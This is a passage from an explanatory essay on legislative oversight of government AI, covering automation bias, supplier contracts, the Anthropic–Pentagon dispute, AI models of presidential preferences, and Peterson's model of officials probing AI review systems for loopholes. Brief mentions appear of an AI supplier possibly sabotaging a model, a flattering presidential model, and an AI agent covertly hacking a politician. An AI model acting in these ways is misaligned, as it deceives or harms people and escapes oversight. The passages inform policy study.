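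The reviewers signed the decisions but had little chance of noticing the pattern. The supplier knew about the update, but perhaps not that it would affect small clinics. The designer could have tested the new version on old claims before using it. The head of the office decided how many reviewers to employ and whether to accept updates without testing them. The minister has probably never heard of the update but answers to the legislature for all of this.

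Most of the blame here belongs to the head and the designer, who could have prevented the harm with modest effort. But everyone involved can blame somebody else. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the office to name an official who approves every new version and has the power to stop it. Kolt also asks whether an AI agent may delegate part of its task to other agents. If the office's agent sent medical letters to another company's agent for checking, the named official would have to answer for that company's agent too.

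Without such a rule, blame may fall on the most junior person. Green (2021) warns in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that vendors and agencies can use human oversight to shift responsibility onto frontline staff. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that its scores could be wrong and said staff should override them where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania said its child welfare model did not "dictate" which reports staff investigated, because supervisors had full discretion. Such statements may be accurate, but they leave the employee who receives a bad score to answer for it.

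A named official also needs to know what the system is doing after its launch. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* draws on interviews with six German officials, each from a different agency. Units responsible for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity could veto projects, but they usually became involved only when something changed, such as a project's data or stage of development. Agencies generally did not treat oversight as continuous after approval. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to these units.

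The article's six interviewees were recruited through a course on AI and cannot represent German government, let alone other countries. Still, one-off approval is a poor fit for an AI agent whose supplier can change its behaviour without anyone in the agency starting a new project. The article proposes giving much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, but keeping some of it central because staff who work with an agent may let it influence their judgment. The interviewees also described colleagues who were already overworked and saw supervising faulty digital tools as a burden, so agencies would have to give staff time for it.

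### Human review

The usual legal answer is to put a person between the software and the decision. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches:

| Approach | Number of documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | European Union's General Data Protection Regulation |
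| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having staff give token approvals, as the Dutch grants officials did. Twelve of the policies in this group let people ask for human intervention after a decision, but people must know about this right and have the means to use it.

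Policies that emphasise discretion assume that officials can tell when the software is wrong. Green found that most research contradicts this. People tend to defer to automated systems, a habit known as automation bias. They may overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

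Officials who do override software may make matters worse. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Policies that call for "meaningful" review do not define it precisely, but they generally expect reviewers to understand how the system works, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green argues that many officials already have this authority and use it badly, and that the other conditions are unlikely to help or extremely hard to meet.

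His evidence leaves room for human reviewers to be useful. He accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, so an official with software may do better than one without it. But it is doubtful that the official will reliably catch the software's mistakes. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, however, did override many of their model's errors. They could draw on what callers had told them, whereas a reviewer who sees only an AI agent's summary has nothing to check it against.

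Later experiments had less uniform results. In a 2023 article, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, on civil servants, did not find this pattern, but it took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, when officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

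*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, uses an experiment in Wisconsin that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendations in real cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but the tool alone would have done worse than the judge.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing any use of an algorithm and to give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. An agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Public approval would be slow and hard to organise for thousands of systems, but the demand for evidence is reasonable. The benefits office could gather that evidence by adding files with known errors to its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch, much as airports add images of fake weapons to luggage scans.

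### The cost of checking everything

Careful review takes a lot of labour. If an agency makes a million decisions a year and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each, the agency needs about 333,000 hours of review, or some 190 full-time reviewers. At two minutes each it needs only 19, but that is too little time to read a medical file properly.

Even the 190 reviewers might achieve little. Suppose the software gets 2 per cent of the million decisions wrong, or 20,000. The reviewers catch half of these errors but also overturn 1 per cent of the correct decisions by mistake. They remove 10,000 errors and add 9,800, so a year of paid work reduces the total by only 200. If they overturned only one correct decision in 1,000, they would add just 980 errors and cut the total by almost half. An agency that counts only the errors its reviewers catch could not tell these two cases apart, because the count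 would be 10,000 in both.

Reviewing only refusals would cost less. If the software refused a fifth of claims, about 38 people could spend 20 minutes on each refusal. This would protect claimants better than two-minute checks on everything, but it would miss claims the software had wrongly approved.

Some agencies may not have even that many people to spare. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026. He wanted AI agents to do the work and "then report back to us", Will reports. He was talking mainly about computer networks, not decisions on benefits, and he would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal access and the agency monitored its networks continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in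 the loop.

Restricting what an agent can do is often a better safeguard than asking a tired person to approve everything it does. Restrictions work well for a network agent, which can do little damage if it has little access. They offer less protection when an agent decides benefit claims, because it can ruin claimants without exceeding its permissions.

### Correcting errors and finding the victims

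Suppose the statute lets the benefits office question medical letters only after 180 days, but the office's rule-based system does so after 90. Once somebody finds the error, a programmer can quickly correct it for later claimants. The office can also rerun the 200,000 claims from the past year and list everyone it should not have asked for a second letter. The rerun includes people who never complained, so a legislature could require the office to contact or repay them without waiting for an appeal. That would have helped in Michigan, where many victims of false fraud findings had not appealed.

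Recomputing old cases does not undo all the harm. The office can identify a woman this way who abandoned her claim when it demanded another letter, but it cannot give back the flat she lost while she had no income. It may not know whether she would have qualified, because she never finished the claim.

Agencies can also use recalculation against people. Robodebt recalculated old payments and sent out bills. A legislature that requires an agency to recalculate past cases should therefore say whether the agency may collect money as well as pay it, and how far back it may go.

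The ease of correcting software has to make up for the number of claims a single error affects. Suppose 100 caseworkers share the office's 200,000 claims a year, and 5 per cent of claimants are self-employed. If one caseworker misreads the rule on self-employment for three years, she gets 300 claims wrong. Software with the same fault gets 10,000 wrong every year, so the office would have to find and fix it within 11 days to keep the total to 300. The other caseworkers would make different mistakes, and a human office might well do more harm overall, but no single misunderstanding would affect every self-employed claimant.

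An office can limit the damage by introducing a new version gradually. If it uses the new version for 1 per cent of claims in the first month, the fault affects about eight self-employed people before the office decides whether to use it more widely. This helps only if someone checks those few claims closely.

### When an office cannot switch the system off

Some faults take months to fix, and a committee may want the office to stop using the system in the meantime. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* applies an old complaint about the federal bureaucracy to AI. The title is legally wrong, since software has no employment rights and an agency can withdraw it overnight, but it may be right in practice about an agency that has nobody left to do the work.

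If a claim takes a caseworker two hours, the benefits office needs about 230 caseworkers to decide 200,000 claims a year. Suppose it has kept only 40, who can decide 35,000 a year. If it switches off its AI agent, the backlog grows by almost 14,000 claims a month. Sick people who would have received the allowance in a week may then wait a year, so a shutdown could harm more claimants than the fault did.

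The office has a few ways to avoid this choice. It could return to an earlier version, if the fault is new and the supplier still offers that version. It could let the agent continue to approve claims but send every refusal to a person. Or it could pay claimants provisionally and check their claims later, which protects them but costs money that the office may never recover. All these options are easier if the office plans them before launch and practises them, as hospitals do for power cuts, because an untested plan may depend on caseworkers who left years ago.

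### Why people feel they lose control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr used a survey experiment to test how the public reacts to this kind of dependence. Each of the 1,198 participants in the United Kingdom read three scenarios, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some scenarios described officials doing the work, and others described AI doing it with clear advantages. The rest described the advantages but added one of three warnings: that government might become unable to manage without AI, that people might not be able to challenge its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

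Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased people's sense that they were losing control. On a scale from 1 to 7, this feeling rose from 4.14 when officials did the work to about 4.5 when AI did it well. Among people who read any of the warnings, it reached about 5.4, and trust fell below its level in the scenarios with human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of these people wanted the state to use less AI.

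Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI because it saves time, people like the results, and both come to depend on it before the problems are obvious. The experiment supports part of this, since people could value the benefits and still feel less in control. But it could not follow anyone over time. It also compared AI described with a warning to human officials described without one. People who had read that officials can be arbitrary, or that appeals against them are slow, might also have felt less in control.

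These answers measure feelings, which may not match how much control people have. A claimant might trust a fast system whose errors she cannot see, or distrust one that is easier to challenge than the caseworker it replaced. A legislature that judged the first system by public trust would miss its errors.

### What agencies can demand from suppliers

An agency that rents its AI also depends on the supplier's cooperation. Government Executive found that 102 uses in the 2025 federal inventory ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot. The starting price can be low. Anthropic was offering agencies its Claude models for $1 per user until 31 October 2026, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). That price does not include the cost of retraining staff and rebuilding systems if an agency later wants to stop using the models.

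Trade secrets make it harder to judge what an agency has bought. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his risk score, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing, partly because judges remained free to disregard them. But a judge who cannot see how a score was calculated has little basis for deciding when to disregard it, so secrecy weakens the safeguard the court relied on.

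The US government has now given itself stronger rights in its contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The clause took effect in October 2026 and lets the government test the language models it buys for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend their use at any time. Suppliers must report within seven days any change that makes a model materially more biased, less accurate or less well protected by safeguards.

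The clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Suppliers must also report material violations within 72 hours. These terms help an agency a good deal, because it could otherwise have no right to test the product or learn of an update.

The contract terms still leave gaps. The supplier has to recognise that a change is material before it reports it, and the benefits office decides more than 3,800 claims in seven days. An agency that uses its right to suspend a model still has to find caseworkers to do the work. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier breached it, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 per cent of the order. On a $4 million order with decommissioning costs of $3 million, the agency would have to pay at least $2 million itself.

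The rights also belong to the executive, so a congressional committee or a claimant would still have to get the test results from the agency. And the clause is less secure than a statute because it is a policy that GSA can rescind.

An agency could depend less on its supplier by using an open-weight model, which the supplier publishes for anyone to download. The agency could then keep a copy, rerun old decisions and continue working if the supplier went bankrupt. But it would need its own engineers to run and secure the model, and it still might not know what data the supplier used to train it.

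### The dispute over Anthropic

A contract can also end for reasons unrelated to how well a system works. In early 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over safeguards against using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government and ordered all agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and agencies began to stop using Claude. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that the company then sued in two courts.

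On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, ruled mostly for Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it proper notice. She also noted that the government was discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling barred the administration from enforcing the measures challenged in the case, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

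On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation under another statute by two votes to one, so the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

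Civilian agencies took different approaches. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and that an Energy Department official said "everybody wants" it. In September the commerce secretary described the government and Anthropic as "in tune," and the next day a senior Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk.

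If an agency relied on one supplier, an order like Trump's could cause the same staffing crisis as a serious software fault, even if the software worked perfectly. The agency might also lose access to the model that made its past decisions, and then it couldn't rerun them for an auditor or a court.

The court majority's concern about suppliers is legitimate, whether or not it was justified in Anthropic's case. A company that controls a model can change or withdraw it in a way that no single group of caseworkers could. But a president who can exclude a company from government work can also discourage other suppliers from refusing harmful uses. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that other businesses might avoid the company for fear of becoming the administration's next target.

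Anthropic's restrictions might have protected the public from some abuses, but Congress did not write them, and the company could have given them up in the negotiations. To set lasting limits on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, Congress would have to pass a statute that binds the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses.

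## Whether AI shifts control from the legislature to the executive

Congress and the president both control federal agencies. Congress writes their statutes and approves their budgets, and the president chooses most of their heads. An agency can therefore become easier for the president to direct and harder for Congress to check. President Trump needed only an order to tell every agency to stop using Claude, whereas Congress would have had to pass a statute to set its own limits on how the Pentagon uses AI.

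In the earlier example, the House prefers a policy at 0.2, the Senate at 0.3 and the president at 0.8, and the statute is at 0.4. The president tells the agency to apply the statute as if it were at 0.8. Reluctant staff might move policy only to 0.6, while an AI agent that does exactly as instructed moves it to 0.8. Congress can't correct either result without overriding a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. If staff had drifted to 0.9, an agent that brought policy back to 0.8 would please all three. But an agent that follows instructions exactly will usually help the president most, because the people who write its instructions work for the executive.

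### A model of the president's preferences

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that the main limit on presidents has been practical rather than constitutional. One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees, many of whom can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened.

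A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, expects AI to remove this limit by serving as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would use it to check memos and recommendations against his preferences. Staff would periodically show him a sample of the model's decisions and correct it where he disagreed. The model could supply a presidential view on matters he had never thought about, such as a wetlands permit or an organic food label.

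In the invented benefits office, such a model might infer from a speech about idle claimants that the president wants a strict reading of "too ill to work". The office's AI agent could apply that reading the next morning. A committee that later looked into the change might find that nobody had ordered it.

Rozenshtein also expects AI to expand what presidents can do, through more frequent emergencies, automated propaganda, secret military systems and near-perfect enforcement of the law. Of these, enforcement matters most for Congress's control over its own statutes. Legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that agencies will ignore most minor violations. If Congress sets a fine of $5,000 and the agency catches one offender in 50, the average fine per offence is $100. If software catches everyone, the average rises to $5,000, although Congress has not voted for any increase. A president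 could argue that the constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed requires this.

The Supreme Court has since strengthened the president's legal control. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it held, six to three, that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the ruling will apply to members of dozens of similar commissions. The Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case, and it did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by agency heads.

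AI could make the president's power to dismiss commissioners much more useful by showing what a commission's staff are doing. Congress still has procedural tools, because the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must act. For example, Congress could bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members, and the Senate could then stop it from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. This would work however reliably the commission's software followed orders, but it would also block decisions that everyone wanted.

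### What has happened and what is prediction

Rozenshtein's main real-world example is from early 2025, when federal employees received a "Fork in the Road" email offering them deferred resignation. In his lecture, he said that DOGE had used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to classify the replies, and had later used AI to judge whether employees' work was critical. He was more cautious in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a later conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, where he said that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far DOGE had got. Sorting employees' emails is also a much more limited use of AI than making decisions in the president's name.

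The cancelled humanities grants are a closer match, because a few DOGE staff used ChatGPT for a job that would once have needed the agency's own experts to cooperate. But the staff gave a short prompt to an ordinary chatbot rather than using a model of the president's mind.

Rozenshtein names no agency that must run its decisions through a presidential AI model for approval. In May 2026, he, O'Keefe and their co-authors acknowledged that advanced AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch.

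Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government could build any of this within three to five years. He cited a second US strike on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025. Trump had said he would not have wanted the second strike, but Rozenshtein thought he would have, provided it brought no bad publicity. If two experts on presidential power can't settle what the president wanted in such a prominent case, his speeches may be poor training data. Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn new facts by deliberating, and that a president might prefer models trained on the views of expert cabinet members.

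Rozenshtein replied that the model doesn't have to be perfect, only more faithful to the president's wishes than the officials it replaces. He expects it to matter most in obscure offices where nobody now spends much time on what the president wants, and least near the Oval Office. His most plausible example is asylum, where a president would only need to control one number and the model would not need a subtle understanding of the president's thinking. An agency could run every application through a scoring model, and one president could set the threshold so that almost nobody qualified, while the next could set it so that almost everybody did.

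### The case for obedient administration

Goldsmith also asked why tighter presidential control would be bad, since voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. If a candidate promises stricter disability rules and wins, caseworkers who keep applying the old ones are frustrating the election result, and voters cannot remove them. Presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to control the bureaucracy. If an AI system obeyed the law as well as the president, Goldsmith saw no reason to call the result dictatorship.

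Rozenshtein answered that this argument depends heavily on its condition about obeying the law. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system follow the law reliably, and Congress may lack the votes, or in some cases the constitutional power, to require it. He suggested that people imagine the same tool in the hands of a president they oppose. Policy could also swing much further at each change of government. A woman with a chronic illness might qualify for the allowance under one president, lose it under the next and regain it four years later, even though the statute never changed.

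The disagreement ended up being more about democracy than about AI. One view is that the president has a special mandate because only the president and vice president are elected by the whole country. The other is that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service better reflects the public's wishes.

The president's election is a better reason to override caseworkers than to override Congress, because a strict reading imposed by the president overrides the legislators who created the allowance, and voters elected them too. Even so, Congress would do better to define "too ill to work" in the statute, if it can agree on a definition, than to rely on caseworkers, who may resist a generous law as readily as a harsh order.

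### Advice to the president and the fight over records

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects the larger change to come from information moving up to the president, rather than preferences moving down. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, imagines a single system in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents, perhaps one for each cabinet department. Each agent would search its own classified and unclassified data, and the president would query them all through one interface. Keeping the agents separate might stop one agent's invented fact from reaching the others and would help investigators trace a mistake to the agent that made it. He warns that a system that tends to flatter its user could create a dangerous echo chamber.

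An AI system used by the president would be unusually hard for Congress to oversee. Most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president does not have to follow. DiNapoli thinks the Presidential Records Act of 1978 may cover some of the system's training data, the president's prompts and the answers. Congress could also refuse to fund the system unless it kept adequate logs. But even if records were kept, the president could claim executive privilege to withhold them from Congress.

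Three months after DiNapoli's article, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the records law unconstitutional because it "aggrandizes the legislative branch", according to CBS News' *Justice Department says law requiring president to turn over records at end*. A letter to that office, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), called the opinion an unacceptable attempt to undermine Congress's authority.

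On 20 May, Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep following the Presidential Records Act. Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that new White House guidance had anticipated some official business on personal devices but included no provision for preserving the messages. Bates held that Congress may regulate these records because the government has a property interest in what its officials create. His injunction covers the White House and its chief of staff but not Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally.

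The administration argues that the papers belong to Trump, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that judges at the October appeal hearing pressed the administration's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his records would end. If the administration wins, a president could delete chatbot conversations, such as those Raskin and Garcia want to examine, before Congress had a chance to argue about privilege.

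### Why Congress may gain less from AI

O'Keefe and colleagues hypothesise more broadly that advances in AI will by default strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. Data centres and the files that contain a model are easier to control than millions of people with their own skills and opinions. A president can direct these resources towards one aim, while Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'", with two chambers, many committees and members who often put party before institution. The executive also has more work it could give to AI.

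Speed adds to the executive's advantage. Courts can sometimes stop an unlawful programme before it does much damage, but if an agency acts on 100,000 cases overnight, courts can only repair the harm afterwards. AI could also hide who acted. If a government AI agent broke into a politician's computer, it might be hard to prove which agency had sent it.

Nobody has measured whether AI is already shifting power from Congress to the executive. Some of Congress's weakness has nothing to do with technology. For example, GAO's audit of DOGE was blocked, and committees are reluctant to investigate a president from their own party.

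### Checks that a later government can learn

Legislatures usually try to restrain the executive with procedures such as written criteria, reviews and records. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that by building such procedures around AI, agencies can also make it easier for a later government to abuse its power.

His argument starts with the uncertainty of AI output. An AI system might estimate an 83 per cent chance that a proposed action is lawful, but an agency has to decide whether to go ahead, so it sets thresholds, standard reasons and rules for record-keeping. Each proposal then either passes or is flagged for delay, revision or rejection. These checks catch plainly illegal proposals, but the law leaves many cases open to argument, and officials who can submit one draft after another can learn which arguments pass.

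Suppose a new government wants to cut disability payments in cities that voted against it. The benefits office's AI review system flags a rule that names those cities. It also flags a second version, aimed at patients of large public clinics, because the draft gives no medical reason for singling them out. The system approves a third version, which demands extra evidence from clinics whose patients have unusually high approval rates. Most of those clinics are in the same cities. With human reviewers, the government would have had to persuade several people who might disagree with one another, and one of them might have called a journalist.

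Peterson's model has three stages. A legislature and other institutions first set up safeguards, which are slow to change. Agencies then adopt AI under pressure to save money and reduce delays. Finally, a new government inherits the system, and there is some chance that this government is autocratic. Three quantities describe what it inherits:

- Scale, *x*, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, from 0 to 1.
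- Codification, *s*, is how standardised and repeatable the review is, also from 0 to 1.
- Safeguards, *r*, limit how many drafts political leaders can submit, separate the people who test a proposal from those who carry it out, and speed up challenges and remedies.

The probability that an autocratic government finds at least one damaging action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter is

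*p* = 1 − exp(−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*)).

The sum in the inner brackets is the average number of such actions the government would find, and the exponential term is the chance that it finds none. The baseline *μ*₀ is the part of the risk that does not depend on standardised AI review, and the coefficient *η* measures how much that review adds. Stronger safeguards lower both. The formula multiplies scale by codification because scale gives the government more places to try, and codification makes what it learns in one place more useful in others.

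This example uses invented values of *μ*₀ = 0.02 and *η* = 0.5. If a country uses AI review for a fifth of its decisions and has standardised it only lightly (*x* = 0.2, *s* = 0.3), the sum is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, and *p* is about 5 per cent. If it expands AI review to four-fifths of its decisions and standardises it heavily (*x* = 0.8, *s* = 0.9), the sum is 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.38, and *p* is about 32 per cent. These figures apply only if an autocratic government takes office. If the chance of that is one in ten, the overall risk in the second case is about 3 per cent.

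Safeguards can offset much of the increase. If they halve *η*, the 32 per cent falls to 18 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts helps for the same reason. If each draft has a 1 per cent chance of success, a government has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only an 18 per cent chance in 20.

### When more codification does harm

An autocratic government can also break the law openly, but codification makes this harder because it leaves clearer evidence. Peterson assumes that the chance that open abuse succeeds, *F*₀, falls as codification increases, but by less with each increase, since the first records and written rules expose the most blatant violations. Meanwhile, the chance that abuse within the rules succeeds keeps rising.

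A little more codification increases the total risk when

(1 − *F*₀)*ηx* > −d*F*₀/d*s*.

The right-hand side is how much the extra codification still reduces open abuse. The left-hand side is how much the extra codification helps a government that works within the rules, counting only cases where open abuse would have failed. We can see where the balance changes by keeping the values above with *x* = 0.8 and assuming that open abuse has a 40 per cent chance of success without codification, and that this chance falls as 0.4 × exp(−3*s*).

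| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 32% | 33% |

The total risk is lowest at a codification of about 0.41. In a country that used AI review for only a fifth of its decisions, the risk would keep falling until codification reached about 0.84, because the government would have fewer opportunities to use what it had learned. Raising codification above 0.41 can therefore reduce the risk in one country but increase it in another.

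This reversal happens because *s* combines auditability, which is how well overseers can see and challenge what an agency did, with standardisation, which is how stable and reusable the criteria are for insiders who want to get a proposal through. When Peterson separates the two, more auditability always lowers the risk in his model and more standardisation always raises it. If auditability in the example stays at 0.9 but standardisation falls to 0.3, the total risk drops from 33 to about 15 per cent.

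An agency could do this by keeping full logs, sending more borderline proposals to independent human reviewers, and limiting how many drafts political appointees can run through the test. Hiding the criteria from the public would not help, because the people Peterson worries about already work inside the agency. The reforms would cost money, though, because human reviewers can handle only so many cases.

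Less standardisation also makes two claimants with the same illness more likely to get different decisions, as happened with the disability judges whose approval rates varied widely. The model's measure of failure does not include this inconsistency. A legislature may reasonably want strict standardisation for individual benefit decisions and less for reviews of political leaders' proposals.

### What the result depends on

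Peterson assumes, without showing, that standardised review helps insiders learn faster. His conclusion that the risk of abuse within the rules rises depends largely on that assumption. He acknowledges that codification might also settle unclear points of law and leave less room for manipulation. For example, a statute that defined "too ill to work" precisely would leave the new government fewer interpretations to try. If codification settled such points quickly enough, the reversal could disappear.

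The model's other assumptions have less effect on the general direction of its results. The risk still rises with scale and codification even if the two aren't simply multiplied together. The basic model treats openings for abuse in different agencies as independent, but agencies often share software, so a trick that worked in one could work in many. If an autocratic government chose between open abuse and abuse within the rules instead of trying both, reforms against open abuse would achieve nothing once abuse within the rules was more likely to succeed.

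Peterson has not tested the model on data. He predicts that after a change of government, contested actions that still pass formal review will be more common where AI review is widespread and standardised. The effect should be strongest where insiders get quick feedback on their drafts. A researcher could compare similar agencies before and after an election, but would need internal records of rejected drafts, which a government has little reason to release.

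He also predicts that governments will only partly undo systems they expanded during a crisis. In an extension of the model, larger systems cost more to redesign, so even a democratic government may stop before the risk returns to a safe level. This fits the difficulty of withdrawing an AI agent from an office once most of its caseworkers have left.

### Parliamentary systems

Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that somebody could write a version of his argument for any government, since every leader depends on layers of subordinates. But his worry about Congress depends partly on American institutions. Congress can remove a president only by impeachment, and conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, the lower house can bring down the government by a simple majority, and the prime minister cannot veto its laws.

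A parliament that disliked how an AI agent interpreted "too ill to work" could therefore correct it much more easily, if a majority wanted to. Often it does not, because most members support the government. The Australian parliament did not remove the government that ran Robodebt, and the royal commission began only after voters had. The Dutch cabinet resigned over childcare benefits, but only years after the harm began.

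In these countries, AI might shift power from backbenchers and opposition parties to the cabinet more than it shifts power between branches. In coalition governments where different parties run different ministries, a central model of the prime minister's preferences could also let one party steer ministries that its partners are supposed to control.

Peterson's argument carries over more directly, because his model requires only a change of government and a review system that stays in place afterward. But a new prime minister with a secure majority has less use for loopholes, since parliament can change the law openly. The danger is probably greater where a coalition partner, an upper house or a constitutional court would block the change, because the government could gain a good deal from a version of it that passes review without a vote.

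## AI and new legal powers for the overseers

A legislature needs people to find out how the government uses AI, and overseers have few of them. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, told senators that the agency would shrink from 3,556 full-time staff in 2025 to 3,210 in 2027 even if Congress raised its funding by 5.9 per cent. The federal government employs nearly 3 million people, or roughly 900 for each GAO employee. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, alone made more than $95 billion in improper payments in 2025. GAO spends at least 95 per cent of its resources on work that Congress requests or requires, which leaves little time to look for problems that no member has raised.

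Congress has 535 voting members, who have to legislate and campaign as well as oversee agencies. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from Georgetown University, describes congressional committees as short of resources and many of their staff as generalists. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has lost 19 per cent of its staff since the end of 2024, and these offices now issue fewer reports, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*.

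The overseers also have more AI to examine. At 11 agencies that GAO reviewed, the number of AI uses nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) has 367 listed uses to watch. It also received 21,365 hotline contacts in six months, about 117 a day, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

### What overseers do with AI now

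VA OIG inspectors have begun using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and notes of what they saw on site, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026).

They used it again in a national review of patients whom VA hospitals hold against their will for mental health reasons. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (2026) describes the results. The inspectors collected local policies from 119 facilities and found that about a fifth were incomplete, unsigned or both. Nearly all the facilities with a policy said it agreed with state law, but the inspectors did not check. A language model could make that check practical by comparing each policy with the relevant statute, so that lawyers would only need to examine apparent conflicts. AI cannot analyse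 records that nobody kept, so it could not have helped with the review's main finding, that only 48 of 133 facilities tracked these holds at all.

Five months earlier, VA OIG had criticised how the department managed the same chatbot. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that VA had not classed Copilot Chat as high-impact and that its leaders compared it to a search engine, although clinicians used it for patient documentation. The inspectors' use is easier to defend because they can check a summary against the transcript before anyone acts on it. But if Copilot tends to miss a certain kind of error, the department's staff and its inspectors may now both miss it.

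Nobody can yet say how much this helps. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes an approval process that begins with tests on public data, but gives no figures for time saved or facts missed. The office could measure both by having two teams review the same transcripts, one with Copilot and one without.

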